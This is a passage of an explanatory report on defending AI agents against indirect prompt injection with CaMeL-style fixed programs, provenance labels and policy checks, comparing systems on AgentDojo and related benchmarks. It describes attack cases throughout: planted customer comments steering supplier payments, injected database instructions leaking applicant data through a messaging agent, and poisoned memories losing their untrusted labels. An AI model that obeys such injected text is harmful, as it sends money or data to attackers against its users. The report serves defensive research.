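2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
3. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels on the arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

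As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the reader can change the value of a variable but can't give the planner instructions.

Suppose a staff member asks the shop's agent to summarise the comments. Without CaMeL, the agent reads them in the same context in which it decides what to do next. If one contains a command to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent may obey. With CaMeL, the program is fixed beforehand:

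comments = getComments()

summary = reader("Summarise these", comments)

show(summary)

The program has no step for sending email, and a comment can't add one. The summary carries the label "customer comments", and the policy allows staff to see text with that label. The planted comment's false claim about faster deliveries can appear in the summary with or without labels.

Now suppose the staff member writes, "Pay the recommended supplier £500." Without labels, the agent finds a note based on the planted comment, chooses the supplier it praises, and pays. With CaMeL, the program might be:

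notes = findNotes("glassware suppliers")

name = reader("Which supplier do these recommend?", notes)

account = lookUpAccount(name)

pay(account, 500)

| Value | Sources on its label |
|---|---|
| notes | Customer comments |
| name | Customer comments |
| account | Customer comments, the shop's supplier list |
| 500 | Staff request |

If the policy allows only staff and the shop's own records to determine who gets paid, the interpreter stops before the last line and asks the staff member. The account number is genuine, but the choice of account depended on a customer's comment.

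The shop could relax the policy to allow payments to any account on its supplier list. This would still stop payments to an invented account, but not to a listed supplier that the attacker is promoting. Somebody has to make such choices for every tool and keep the policies up to date.

Labels can also reduce the number of approval prompts because, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out, the agent needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. When it does ask, the prompt could show that the choice of supplier came from a customer's comment, which an ordinary payment prompt leaves out.

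### Security and lost work

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but it also fails to complete many legitimate tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the usual loop of choosing a tool and reading the result, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off.

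Much of the security comes from fixing the program in advance. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed an action that the program would never contain. For example, an attacker can't steal money when the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, because the program has no payment step. The labels matter in the other 47, where the program could already do what the attacker wants. The request to pay the recommended supplier is this kind of case.

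CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent running on GPT-4o.

Small models have particular trouble writing the programs. Xu and colleagues compared several defences, including their own system, CapLite, on 15 open models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. They also tested CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard, in which the model plans a network of tool calls in advance, and DRIFT, in which the model writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments.

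| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT let attacks through when the model wrote rules that were too loose. CaMeL's mistakes were usually safer, but they made it fail the task. With one model, CaMeL had no working program in 68% of runs.

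CapLite, from November 2026, uses ordinary code rather than the model to decide what is allowed. The model commits to a list of payments, emails and other changes before the agent reads any outside text. The code then permits each one only if its recipient, amount and destination appear exactly in the user's request. "Pay the recommended supplier £500" doesn't name a supplier, so CapLite would ask the staff member to confirm one. Such questions counted as failures in the tests, but made up only 8 to 12% of all failures. In 43% of the failures on ordinary tasks, the small model's plan left out a change that the task required.

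Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on professional tasks that several agents work on together, and found that it lowered completion rates less for stronger models. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so these drops don't include tasks that policy checks would have blocked.

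#### Making the rules less strict

Some tasks are impossible under a strict policy because the user wants the agent to act on outside information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must follow external documentation. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, can therefore "endorse" an outside value, accepting it as trusted at a particular point in the program. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but also completed fewer tasks.

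Another approach is to remove unnecessary labels from a value, such as those from comments the agent read but didn't use. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a result and keeps only their labels. It blocked all 34 attack calls when combined with a policy that prohibited consequential actions based on untrusted data.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that labels prevent more useful work as a task involves more tool calls, and that giving the sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce this loss.

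### When a label gets lost

The label that marks text as untrusted can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill et al. had a coordinating agent send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, using one agent to read the database and another to send messages. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. All three agents used CaMeL, so the coordinator treated the database text as untrusted. But it then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker.

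The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with ordinary CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so harder attacks would be a better test.

Compaction can have a similar effect. Because the summary comes back as a user message, Progent treats it as the user's request. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the user had specified the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Progent never allowed payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but it did in 59% or 91% of cases when it worked from the summary, depending on the model that wrote the list. Their fix is to authenticate each user message when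 it arrives and give Progent those messages unchanged, while the agent reads the summary. None of 40 attacks succeeded with this fix.

#### Labels in long-term memory

Long-term memory creates the same risk over days or weeks. Suppose the shop's agent saves a note about the praised supplier on Monday, and a staff member asks it to pay the recommended supplier on Friday. If the memory stores only the text, nothing on Friday shows that the note came from a customer. The program may then label the note as the shop's own record, and the policy will allow a payment it would have stopped on Monday. To prevent this, the program has to save the label with the note and restore it on retrieval.

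Several systems from 2026 limit what poisoned text can make an agent do. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested an agent that summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary came back as trusted and the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. MemLineage kept a link from the summary to the document and blocked the email. That test followed a script, so it shows only that the mechanism works as designed. In 20 trials with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent attempted the forbidden action 25% of the time without a defence and never with MemLineage.

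MemLineage has to estimate how strongly each memory influenced the next, and it can lose the link when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated strength starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

If the system ignores links weaker than 0.3, the fifth summary no longer counts as untrusted. A lower threshold would keep that summary marked as untrusted but would also mark more notes that are harmless.

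Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, avoid such estimates by giving every result the strictest combination of its inputs' labels. Each label has two parts, c for how confidential the value is and i for how trustworthy it is. In simplified notation, the rules are:

combined label = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

allow the call only if c ≤ c_tool and i ≥ i_tool

Here c_tool is the highest confidentiality level of data the tool may receive, and i_tool is the lowest trust level it accepts. Suppose staff data has a trust level of 2, customer comments have 0, and the payment tool requires at least 2. The supplier's account number then gets the lower of the two data levels, min(0, 2) = 0, so SPA rejects the payment. When SPA saves a result, it also saves the label. A later planner receives only a description of the result, so text hidden in the saved value can't influence the plan.

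The label checks cut the attack success rate on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 0.4% to zero, but the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, the checks cut the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.2%, while task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. These attacks were a weak test of memory, because only 0.6% succeeded even when later planners could see the stored values and there were no label checks.

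Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes letting an agent act on an untrusted memory if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the important detail, such as the payee, or if the user approves that exact action. Repeating a claim in ten comments doesn't help an attacker, because none of the comments is a trusted source. In Louck's own benchmark, no attacks succeeded against this defence on any of eight models, while attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. The defence depends on the program labelling each source correctly when it first saves the text.

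The shop might use its supplier list and the bank as its two trusted sources. Both could confirm that the account belongs to a real supplier, and the payment would then go through, even though neither source would show whether the supplier's deliveries have become faster.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead describes a system that saves its tracking data at the end of a session. In the paper's example, the agent stores a confidential forecast on day 1. When the agent uses it in a report on day 4, the system reloads the record of where the forecast came from.

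### Harm without a forbidden action

None of these methods checks whether a statement is true. The agent is supposed to show staff a summary of the comments, so a policy would normally allow a summary that includes the false claim. If a staff member believes the claim and places the order personally, the agent hasn't done anything forbidden.

The evaluations often leave out this kind of harm. One of AgentDojo's attacks only tries to get a sentence into the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues excluded its 20 cases from their attack counts for each model because CapLite doesn't defend against it. Louck's guarantee doesn't cover biased answers, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the gaps in CaMeL's protection. Such attacks may also be among the easiest, since false facts worked best in Xie and colleagues' tests.

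Outside text can also influence which part of a fixed program runs. If the program orders from whichever supplier customers prefer, a false comment can change which supplier it chooses without adding a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that control a computer screen. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got past the researchers' defences, although a check of the page's code caught some versions.

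Labels can still help by showing people where an answer came from. If the agent marks its recommendation "based on one customer comment", the staff member has a reason to check the delivery records before ordering.
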